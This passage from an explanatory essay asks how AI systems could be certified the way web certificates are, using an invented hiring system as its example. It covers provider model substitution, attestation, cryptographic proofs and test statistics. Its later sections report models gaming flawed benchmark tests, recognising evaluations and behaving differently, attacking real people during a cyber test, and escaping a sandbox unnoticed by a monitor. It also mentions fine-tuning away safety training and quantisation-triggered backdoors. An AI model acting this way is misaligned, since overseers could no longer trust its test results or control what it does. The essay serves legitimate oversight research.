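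| Missed applicants | Left out 72 of the 800 applicants whom all three recruiters had rated suitable (9%) | Test results |
| Exclusions | No tests by age, ethnicity or disability; no other jobs, languages or countries; no opinion on whether the system is lawful | Not applicable |
| Withheld | Weights, system prompt, and all training and test applications | The issuer inspected these in confidence |

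An employer could read this in two minutes. The disparity ratio of 0.88 is above 0.8, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 0.98, so the test does not quite rule out that Shortlister fails the 80% rule. With four times as many applications and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to 0.83–0.93. An issuer should print the interval next to the ratio, and a standard format could require this.

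The one-year term follows New York City's Local Law 144, which requires companies that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post the results on their websites. A register of cards would add a way to compare one company's tool with another's, which the city does not provide. A fixed term is useful even if the operator never modifies the software, because applicants and jobs change.

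Employers' software could read such a certificate as well. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes a similar machine-readable document for AI systems and agents, with a version number, timestamps, a system identifier, a jurisdiction and the name of whoever is responsible for assurance. Software can automatically check that every required field is present and correctly formatted. This check does not establish that the content is true, so a certificate that listed a false ratio of 0.98 instead of the true 0.88 would still pass.

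The certificate would be less useful to someone whom Shortlister had rejected. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) reports a poll of employees affected by the introduction of AI systems. They mainly wanted to take part in the development, but they also wanted clear explanations of the systems' outputs and the reasons for them. The certificate would give average results for 4,000 applications but no reasons for any individual rejection.

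### When the system or its use changes

Suppose Example Recruitment adds a line to the system prompt telling Shortlister to prefer applicants with no gaps in their employment. The weights are unchanged, so a certificate that identified only the model would still seem to apply. But the new line could lower the scores of applicants, mostly women, who had taken time off to care for children, and the ratio of 0.88 might no longer hold. Because the prompt's hash no longer matches the one in the certificate, the certificate does not cover the new version.

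But correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would have the same effect. An issuer could deal with this by rerunning its automated tests after every edit, which would cost little once it had collected the applications and the recruiters' ratings. It would need to replace the applications from time to time so that the operator couldn't adjust the prompt until it passed.

Next, suppose the company leaves the prompt alone and fine-tunes the model on another 5,000 applications. The operator's name is still correct, and the entry on training is true but now incomplete. The test results are for a model the company no longer uses, so the issuer has to test again.

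McKernon and colleagues proposed a more lenient rule for their registry. A new version would need a full entry if, for example, it exceeded the most capable earlier versions in its family by 20% in size, training computation or amount of data, if it scored much higher on a dangerous ability, or if enough time had passed. Otherwise the developer would only have to report its name. This would save paperwork and suit a government that wants to know when models become much more powerful. But an employer relying on Shortlister's test results would need a stricter rule, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training and would rarely reach the 20% threshold. Its effects can still be disproportionately large, as McKernon and colleagues pointed out, citing BadLlama, a project in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2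 model.

Finally, suppose the company starts using version 2.3, exactly as certified, to fill customer service jobs in Canada. Every hash matches and the issuer's signature is valid, but Canada is outside the certificate's scope. The results still accurately describe a test on Irish applications, but they provide little information about applicants with Canadian qualifications and work histories, or about groups that Canadian law protects and the Irish test did not cover. With the shared technical foundation that Grabowicz and colleagues proposed, a Canadian AI office could add its own measures to the existing record.

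A Canadian employer's software should reject the certificate until somebody runs those tests. It could compare the country and purpose in the certificate with the actual ones, much as a browser compares the name in a web certificate with the name in the address bar. The check is harder for an AI certificate because the software may have to rely on the operator to report where the system is in use and what it is deciding, whereas a browser already has the address it requested.

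## Tying a certificate to the model that is actually running

A web server proves at every connection that it holds the private key matching its certificate, so an impostor gains nothing by copying the certificate. A model has no private key. An AI certificate can identify the model by a hash of its weights, but anyone can send that hash along with text from a different model. TLS confirms that a customer has reached the provider's server, but it doesn't confirm which model the server is running, and the customer sees only the text that comes back.

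### One model certified, another served

Suppose that Shortlister, the invented hiring system, has a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each. After the issuer has tested the model, the operator quantises it, rounding its weights to 4 bits each. This shrinks the file from 140 to 35 gigabytes, and the model needs far less hardware. Most scores hardly change, but an applicant who would have scored 71 might now score 69 and miss the shortlist. The issuer measured the disparity ratio of 0.88 on the original model, and nobody has repeated the measurement on the quantised one. The new file has a different hash, but the employer never sees the file and so can't check the hash.

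*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes the same gap, in which an auditor correctly certifies one model and a dishonest provider then deploys another without users being able to tell. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a provider can save money not only through quantisation but also by sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, cutting the model's reasoning short, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. Someone other than the provider may also be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with the text in transit.

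Substitution does seem to happen, at least among unofficial resellers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of services that claim to offer well-known models. The auditors identified 17 such services in 187 research papers, and about 46% of the endpoints they evaluated failed a model identity check. We can infer little from this about how often official providers substitute models.

Outsiders can check whether a provider has substituted another model by comparing the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the certified model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes such a statistical test and notes that simpler fingerprinting methods miss quantised substitutes. A provider that expects these tests can evade them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that use a substitute for only a random share of requests, or that recognise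 test questions and send them to the genuine model. An issuer therefore needs some evidence from inside the service.

### Signed weights

Signing the model's files is the most mature method and takes the fewest resources. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation. A program hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model processes). It lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file. A recipient can check the signature and all the files with a single command.

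The format does not specify whose signatures to trust. A publisher may sign with a company's own certificates, a bare key or a self-signed certificate. An AI certificate scheme would have to add its own list of acceptable issuers.

Publishers can also sign models through Sigstore, a free service for open-source software. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties this account to a temporary key. The publisher signs the model with the key, and a record of the signature goes into a public log. Publishers therefore don't have to guard a key for years, and they can check the log for signatures they did not make. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* illustrates the risk of stolen credentials by citing researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the largest hub for open models. It also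 reports that fewer than 2% of models on the hub used an older signing feature, which required publishers to manage their own keys.

However, a hosting company can verify the signature on one file and then load a different one.

### Records of training

The issuer of Shortlister's certificate had to take the operator's word that the model was trained only on 40,000 past applications. Repeating the training would not show whether this was true because, as Aguirre and Millet point out, the same code and data can produce different weights each time.

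AICert, built by the start-up Mithril Security with the Future of Life Institute, records a model's training as it happens. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. As the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware, the boot program and important system files, so any tampering with them changes the recorded values. AICert then hashes the training code and data, runs the training and hashes the resulting weights. The TPM signs all these hashes with a key that stays inside it. Millet explains in *AICert v1.0* that anyone with access to the training data can then compare its hash with the one in the record.

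AICert is a proof of concept that covers only fine-tuning and requires publicly available data and rented machines in Microsoft's cloud. No third party had audited it when its makers announced it in 2024. Some of their claims go too far. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also list poisoned data among the problems that AICert does not yet address. A hash proves which data were used but doesn't show whether they were poisoned. A record of fine-tuning also can't show that a model was never trained on copyrighted text, since its original developer may have used some.

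Despite these limits, AICert could help the issuer confirm which applications Shortlister was fine-tuned on. An employer could not use it to check which model is answering today.

### Signed responses

A provider could sign every answer it sends. In Guan's AEX design, the customer's software adds a random number to the request and asks for a signed reply. The service puts the request and the response into a fixed format, hashes both and signs the pair. The customer's software then checks the signature.

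Many services send a long answer in chunks, and AEX links these into a chain,

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, Hᵢ is the hash of chunk i together with its position, and ‖ means joining end to end. The chain starts from the hash of the request. If somebody drops, changes or reorders a chunk, the final value no longer matches the one that the service signed.

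Signed responses are useful against resellers. A reseller that swaps in a cheaper model cannot produce the original provider's signature, and the customer can detect changes to the request unless they have agreed to accept them. But Guan states that the signature does not prove which weights the provider used, whether it added a hidden prompt, or whether the answer is true. Song dismisses such a receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Song is right that the receipt cannot detect cheating by the provider, but a signed response that names the wrong model could still be valuable evidence if a former employee later revealed the substitution.

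### Attestation by protected hardware

The closest equivalent of the browser's check uses processors that can run a program in a sealed-off area and report what is in it. A check of Shortlister could work like this:

1. The issuer puts the hashes of the tested model and of the software that runs it into the certificate.
2. When the server starts, its protected hardware hashes the software and the weights that it loads.
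3. The employer's software sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs a report containing this number, the hashes and a public key whose private half never leaves the protected area.
4. The employer's software checks the signature with the chip manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those in the certificate. If they match, it encrypts the application with the public key from the report, so that only the attested machine can read it.

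As in TLS, the random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report. The hash of the software matters as much as the hash of the weights. A program could be written to load the certified model, report that model's hash and then pass the work to another model, so somebody has to inspect the program first.

This method requires the customer to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the provider, and the manufacturer's keys, firmware and design all have to be sound. It is also vulnerable to physical attacks, because the party being checked often has the machine in its own building. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA does not intend its H100 chip's protection to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, says that current versions are generally impractical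 for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. They would be better suited to a smaller model such as Shortlister's.

The hardware is on sale, but the big AI services do not offer this check to their customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, and found that none of them let customers request an attestation when they call a model. Google and Amazon rent out protected machines separately. Ansari thinks vendors' product choices hold the method back more than missing technology does.

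In June 2025, Anthropic published research on a related design, which it called a sketch. Only servers verified as trustworthy can read users' data, because a key server releases the decryption keys to a machine only if the machine's start-up measurements match the expected values. This protects users' data and Anthropic's weights from intruders.

### A certificate for every output

Attestation shows what a machine has loaded, and a signed response shows what a service sent. A per-output certificate, such as the one *Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes, combines the two.

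*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) sets out a chain of signed records covering the training data, the weights, any quantisation, the deployment and each output. Every record after the first contains a hash of the previous one or a reference to it. The deployment record ties a signing key to the hash of the running model and includes a hardware report. The server uses that key to sign each output together with the time, a number it never reuses, and hashes of the prompt and weights.

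Such a chain would at least disclose that Shortlister had been quantised. The quantisation record names the original and compressed models and gives the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Small errors do not guarantee similar behaviour, so an issuer would have to test the compressed version. Sharif cites research in which attackers prepared models that looked harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantised, with a success rate of 88.7%.

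The design makes it optional for a customer checking an output to compare the hash of the weights with a known model, and a customer who skips this step learns only that the provider signed the answer. Even the longer procedure for auditors has no step for verifying the hardware report, so an auditor who followed it exactly would be relying on the provider's own keys throughout. Sharif's text was an individual's draft submitted to the body that writes internet standards, and it expired on 2 October 2026.

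Ansari found academic work on per-output certificates but no vendor that offered them. The nearest thing in production is a signature on a model's reasoning. If a customer sends an earlier block of reasoning back to Anthropic or Google, the service checks the signature to make sure nobody has altered the block. Outsiders cannot use the signature to verify which model wrote an answer.

Sharif had likewise concluded in March that no production system signed outputs in a way that bound them to a model version, and noze describes ordinary logs as the level of proof available in production. Even those logs are off by default in Amazon Bedrock. But Ansari's evidence is limited to documents from May 2026 covering four large vendors, so a smaller company may already offer such a certificate.

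### Spot checks by the issuer

Unlike an ordinary customer, an issuer may hold a confidential copy of the model's weights. It can then rerun a request on its own copy and check whether the answers agree. They may not match exactly even if the model is the same, because adding the same numbers in a different order on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most models) can change the rounding. *DiFR* (2025) is one of several methods designed to tolerate such differences.

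Another method is TOPLOC. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of the intermediate numbers the model computed while answering, and the checker recomputes those numbers with its own copy of the model and compares them with the fingerprint. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) reports that the fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (pieces of text, often whole words), while storing the numbers directly would take 262 kilobytes. Checking is also much faster than generating the answer.

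A provider could cheat by writing the answer with a cheaper model and then running the certified model over it once to obtain the right fingerprint. The issuer would also have to check that the certified model could have generated those words, which requires the settings and random numbers the provider used.

Spot checks work well even if the issuer makes few of them. If a provider substitutes another model for a share p of requests and the issuer checks n requests at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

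1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the provider substitutes another model in 5% of requests, 100 checks have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one substitution. At 1%, the chance falls to 63%, but the provider also loses most of the saving. The calculation assumes that the provider cannot recognise the checks. An issuer could send them from ordinary customer accounts, which would also mean it didn't have to read real people's job applications. This looks like the most practical method for a scheme that has to start soon, though the public still has to trust the issuer.

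### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust either the provider or a chip manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. When a customer sends a prompt, the provider runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment. With a zero-knowledge proof, the check reveals nothing else about the weights. The issuer still has to certify that the commitment belongs to the model it tested.

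The obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. *DiFR* reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *Sable* (2026) puts the same system's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token, which means that the 803-second pass covered about 2,000 tokens. One proof over a finished answer of that length would therefore take about 13 minutes, which is far too slow for a chatbot but tolerable for a disputed loan refusal. *DiFR* also repeats an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, but that estimate assumes a separate proof for every token.

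Proving has since become much faster. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a proof system it developed with outside researchers. *Sable* calculates its proving time at 0.56 trillionths of a second per active weight and token, about one fifty-fourth of zkLLM's, though part of the gain comes from newer hardware. According to Song, the proof still takes about 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the same text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a similar overhead of 70 to 95 times. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of the system as "intermediate progress".

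Some methods save time by checking only a random part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers and then reveals those along one path through the model. This is very fast, but each proof also reveals the weights on that path, which the owner of a secret model may not accept. *TensorCommitments* (2026) also reports a very small overhead.

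| Method | Model tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds to prove, 2.4 seconds to check |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 6 milliseconds to commit, 12 milliseconds to check; a proof of 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes |
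| *TensorCommitments* | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 0.97% of the running time for the provider, 0.12% for the checker |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 450 seconds on a GPU to prove, 10 milliseconds to check |

Song's system is slow for such a small model, but it addresses a weakness of FlashProve. Proof systems work with whole numbers, whereas deployed models use rounded decimals, so FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, this version may choose a different one from the deployed model, and an honest provider then cannot prove its own answer. FlashProve-Next checks samples of the actual computation and allows for rounding.

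Because Song's method checks only a sample, a provider using the default settings could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass every time. Lowering this limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. An AI certificate that relied on such proofs would have to state the limit.

Ansari estimated in September that proofs of this kind were five to ten years from use. That may be too pessimistic, since another improvement as large as the one between zkLLM and FlashProve would bring the computation needed for a proof close to that of running the model. Researchers are also working on proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds in a test on 512 tokens, for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights takes roughly another two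 minutes per billion.

### What a matching hash leaves out

If all these checks succeed, the employer knows that the scores come from the model the issuer tested, but not that the model is safe, because a harmful model can be hashed like any other. Mithril Security created PoisonGPT by editing an open model to spread misinformation, and standard benchmarks did not detect the change. An issuer that relied on those benchmarks would have certified PoisonGPT, and every later check would have confirmed that users were getting the certified model.

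A matching hash may also cover only part of the system. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights, so the hash no longer matches. But an operator can instead put the new training into an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the server loads alongside the original model. The original file's hash still matches, although the model now behaves differently. The certificate therefore has to list every file the server loads, as an OpenSSF manifest can.

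A system prompt is harder to tie to a certificate because it can arrive with each request, long after the machine has measured its software. If Example Recruitment rents its model from another company, that company can attest to the weights but may not know which prompt the certificate covers, so both companies would have to sign something. In AEX, a trusted intermediary that rewrites a request can add a signed receipt for the change. FlashProve-Next instead includes the provider's hidden prompt in the commitment, so a provider that secretly changed the prompt could not produce a valid proof.

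Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover only a single run of the model, but a dishonest provider can also invent the results of the tools an agent uses. If Shortlister looked up applicants' qualifications in a database, the operator could give it a false record. The proof would still be valid, because the model would have processed that record correctly.

Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model, raises the same issue, and the documents may change every day. Ansari found that all four vendors could link answers to their sources, but none secured these links cryptographically. An issuer could hash the whole collection, but the hash would change whenever a document was added. It may be more realistic to certify who can add documents and how the operator checks them.

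### Open weights

Much of this difficulty disappears when people download a model and run it themselves. They can hash the file, compare the result with the certificate and repeat the issuer's tests. If a company hosts the model, they must again trust its server, but checking is still easier than with a secret model. Anyone with enough hardware can carry out the spot checks that would otherwise require an issuer with confidential access. The proofs can also be simpler because they don't need to hide weights that are already public. *Sable*, for example, does not hide them.

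Anyone can also alter the file. Volunteers publish compressed and fine-tuned versions of popular models, each with its own hash, so a certificate for the original covers none of them. Some uploaders give their models names that resemble those of well-known organisations. Users can detect these imitations by checking the signature, if the genuine publisher signs its models.

A certificate cannot restrain somebody who wants an altered model. A person who strips out a model's safeguards and runs it at home has no reason to show anyone a certificate, and revoking the original's certificate does not recall the copies. Ansari reached a similar conclusion about controls on running models in general, finding that fine-tuning removes those built into the model and that no method in the taxonomy was adequate against a state that put large resources into deploying a model. Controls that a hosting platform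 applies from outside can survive fine-tuning, but only while the model stays on the platform.

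## Whether a model's behaviour can be certified

Proof that the certified model is running is useful only if the issuer's findings about that model are true. The findings behind a web certificate are simple, and applying the same approach to AI assumes that an issuer can check the certified property with little effort, that the answer is yes or no, and that the answer stays true until the certificate expires.

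Control of a domain meets all three conditions. The applicant either can or cannot place the requested file on the site, a program can check this in seconds, and few domains change hands during a certificate's lifetime. The check is also hard to cheat, because anyone who can put the file there controls the site. An AI system's behaviour meets the conditions less well.

| Property | Cheap to check? | Yes or no? | True until expiry? |
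|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a domain | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Accuracy | Yes, once somebody has written the questions and the right answers | Only after somebody sets a pass mark | Only while the system and the cases it handles stay the same |
| Fairness | Harder, because the tester needs sensitive personal data | Depends on the measure and the use | Only while the mix of people stays the same |
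| Safety | No, if failures are rare or attackers are skilled | No, since no finite test rules out every failure | A newly discovered attack can end it overnight |

Accuracy comes closest to being certifiable. In an accuracy test, the invented hiring system Shortlister left out 72 of 800 suitable applicants, or 9%. If the limit for passing were 10%, the test would not settle whether Shortlister passes, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 11%. Choosing 10% as the limit is also a judgement about hiring, which cannot be settled by measurement.

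Certifying fairness needs more judgement. Suppose that recruiters rate 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants as suitable. A system that agreed with them perfectly would have a disparity ratio of 0.75 and fail the 80% rule. To pass, it would have to disagree with the recruiters, and the figures do not show whether the recruiters were biased. Equal selection rates can also be a good sign in one use and a bad sign in another. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, Buckley, Byrne and colleagues' rewritten version of the AI card proposal, gives an example from health care. People of colour tend to be in worse health than other patients with the same healthcare spending, so a special care programme that admits the neediest patients would admit them at a higher rate, and a certificate of equal selection rates would be a bad sign.

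### How many tests a failure rate needs

Safety claims are often about rare events, such as a chatbot telling a patient to take a fatal dose. Suppose that a system fails in a share p of uses and an issuer runs n independent tests under the same conditions as real use. The chance that every test goes well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, the issuer sets this chance at 5%:

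(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all n tests, the issuer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Certifying fewer than one failure in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Shortlister's 4,000 applications could at best support a limit of one failure in about 1,300. If the model fails one test, the issuer needs about 47,000 tests in total to certify the limit of one in 10,000, and if it fails two, about 63,000.

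A computer may run 30,000 tests in a few hours if software can recognise a failure. If a person needs five minutes to judge each answer, the work takes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year for one employee. Even a system that fails once in 20,000 uses, half as often as the certificate allows, has only a 22% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. The issuer could reject fewer such systems by running more tests and tolerating a few failures, but this would cost more.

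A failure rate limit of one in 10,000 would still allow 100 failures a day in a system that handles a million requests a day. For a failure that could kill many people, an issuer might want a limit of one in a million, and showing that a system meets it would take three million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. An issuer might write 300 situations and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the rewording makes no difference to how the system responds, those 30,000 tests provide no more evidence than the original 300, and finding no failures rules out only failure rates above 1%.

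### When real use differs from the tests

Suppose that Shortlister misreads half of all two-column CVs, and that none of the test CVs had two columns. It could pass 30,000 tests without a failure. If 2% of real applicants use two columns, it will fail on 1% of applications, a hundred times the certified limit. More tests without two-column CVs would not reveal the problem.

Buckley and colleagues describe a similar flaw in claims that some self-driving cars travel further without a crash than human drivers do. People drive in all weathers, whereas the cars may drive only in near-perfect conditions or switch themselves off just before a crash. Even correct mileage figures therefore don't support the comparison.

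The calculation assumes that requests are random, so it doesn't apply to attackers. If one wording in a million makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards, 30,000 random tests have a 3% chance of finding it. An attacker can keep searching until they find one, then reuse it and post it online. An issuer can also hire skilled attackers to test the system, but it can then certify only how much effort the system withstood, for example that five specialists found no way past the safeguards in two weeks. Safes are rated similarly, by how many minutes they resist an expert with certain tools. An AI system's rating would become outdated sooner, because a method that one person discovers works on every copy of the model.

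One reply is to certify a system for a single use. Buckley and colleagues propose a different set of certificates for each intended use. The issuer of Shortlister's certificate could then test it on a random sample of recent Irish applications, including those with two columns, and the failure rate would be relevant to an Irish employer. Narrow certificates work less well for a general assistant, whose users may ask for anything from a recipe to a legal contract. Its developer would need hundreds of certificates, and many uses would still not be covered.

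Stoica (2026) argues in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* that nobody can foresee all the tasks, tools and settings a system will meet, and that it may later use a tool that did not exist when the issuer tested it. Stoica would keep testing and certification before release as a baseline but centre oversight on continuous, independent assessment of real use. Stoica has a commercial interest in this remedy as a co-founder of Arena, a company that ranks AI models. The objection is still sound for general assistants and agents, but it is weaker for a system like Shortlister, which has one task and no tools.

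### Scores that become targets

A test becomes less useful once developers work towards a good score, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The score is only a proxy for good performance, so a developer can raise it without improving the system. The domain check for a TLS certificate avoids this problem because passing it and controlling the domain are almost the same thing.

The simplest way to game a certification test is to train the model on the test questions. Buckley and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4, which did well on many exams but worse on tests kept out of its training data. They would forbid developers to train on public test data but admit that nobody could directly enforce the rule. Developers may also break the rule by accident, since published questions spread across the web and end up in training data.

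A model can also exploit faults in the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 that had known flaws. The model had to speed up a program, and peralice raised the target so that the model could not easily reach it honestly. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part that the test measured and tuned its solution to the test cases. An issuer that looked only at the score would have certified the program as faster than it would be for customers.

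OpenAI points out that tests can saturate, which means that most new models get nearly everything right. If ten systems all score between 98% and 99%, the differences may come from a few faulty questions, and a certificate would no longer help a buyer choose between them. OpenAI also notes that developers often build tests around misbehaviour they have already seen, so the results may be a poor measure of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

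Buckley and colleagues recommend secret, fresh test data to prevent gaming. Their proposal follows SAIL-ON, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which developers know the aims and structure of a test but not its content. The test data would have two similar parts, one of them public, which developers could use for their own checks. Outside assessors would keep the other part secret and run the model on a machine with no outside connection, so that the questions could not leak.

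Suppose a model scores 99% on the public part of a test, both when the developer runs it and when the assessor does, but only 91% on the secret part. The developer reported its result honestly, but probably trained the model on the public questions or adjusted it to suit them. The certificate should give the 91% score.

If the test questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes and have to trust the issuer's work. A developer may refuse to hand over its model's weights for testing on a sealed machine, and a system that searches the web cannot work normally on one. The issuer could send its questions over the internet instead, but the operator would then see them, and the issuer would need new ones for the next test. Buckley and colleagues concede that good test data take a lot of time and money to collect.

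An operator can repeat a test many times, even if the questions are new each time. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. If the operator may try 20 times, the chance of at least one run without a failure is 64%. The issuer therefore has to count and publish the failed attempts, but it may be reluctant to do so if it depends on the operator's fees.

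### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. Engineers had to write that software, but AI models have become able to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. Keeping the test questions secret does not prevent this, because an unfamiliar question can still look like part of a test.

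The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examines leading models before release. In 96% of runs of one test covered in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings.

A model that considers this possibility may dismiss it or behave the same way regardless, but the issuer can no longer assume that a clean test shows how the model behaves in real use. In the worst case, only the other 4% of runs would be informative, so only 1,200 of 30,000 clean tests would count. The issuer could then certify a limit of one failure in 400 instead of one in 10,000.

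Other measurements give lower rates, partly because they count different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools for reading a model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. A certificate issuer would need to know both to correct a test result.

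Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and found that the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The drop does not necessarily mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests, because Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model did not always put such awareness into words. An issuer that only reads what a model writes will therefore miss some cases.

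Reading the model's reasoning may become even less informative. 凤凰网 reports that, in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could also recognise a test without mentioning it in the transcript.

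Models differ in how much their behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested. peralice put models in a situation designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut, then added one line saying it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If an issuer's tests were as recognisable to Fable 5.2 as this one was with the added line, its certificate could understate the model's shortcut rate almost fivefold. peralice did the work in a couple of days, in one artificial setting, and calls the result very tentative.

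*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models did worse in safety tests of agents than in similar situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

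A certificate might make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the model and the test, so an issuer can't correct its results by a fixed percentage.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. An issuer should therefore count a failed test against a system even if the system recognised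 the test, though it may not be able to give a clean result full weight.

More realistic tests can help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI replays real traffic with a new model before releasing it. The model takes the replayed traffic for a test about as rarely as it does traffic in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, replaying traffic predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases, and more accurately than a set of difficult prompts did in all 4 cases.

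These numbers are small, but the approach suits certification because it also makes the tests resemble real use. However, it requires access to users' conversations, which the developer has but an independent issuer normally does not. A product that nobody has used yet has no conversations to replay. Buckley and colleagues suggest measuring how often a model recognises a test and reporting that figure next to the score, a more modest step that any issuer could take.

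### Short certificates and repeated tests

An AI issuer could copy the web's planned 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes, so that a newly discovered attack would not leave a certificate wrong for long. If it ran 30,000 tests every 47 days, it would run about 233,000 a year. Automation makes that feasible for questions with clear answers, but the issuer would struggle to afford it if people had to judge the results. A short term also would not fix a test that was unrealistic from the start, because repeating it would give the same wrong result.

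The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release can no longer be the main means of control, partly because Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Monitoring real use avoids this problem. The institute prefers gradual release, live monitoring and authorisation that the developer has to renew.

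A system used 10,000 times a day reaches 30,000 uses in three days, all under real conditions. But somebody has to notice the failures. A crash is obvious, but a suitable applicant whom Shortlister wrongly rejects may never find out. To catch such errors, a monitor would have to ask recruiters to read a random sample of rejected applications. Monitoring would also detect some failures only after they had harmed someone, which may be acceptable when a system recommends a poor film but not when it recommends a fatal dose.

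Monitors can also miss deliberate misbehaviour. In another AISI experiment, according to 凤凰网, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A certificate that gave only one of these two figures would mislead its readers, even though both are correct.

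### Certifying the process or the disclosure

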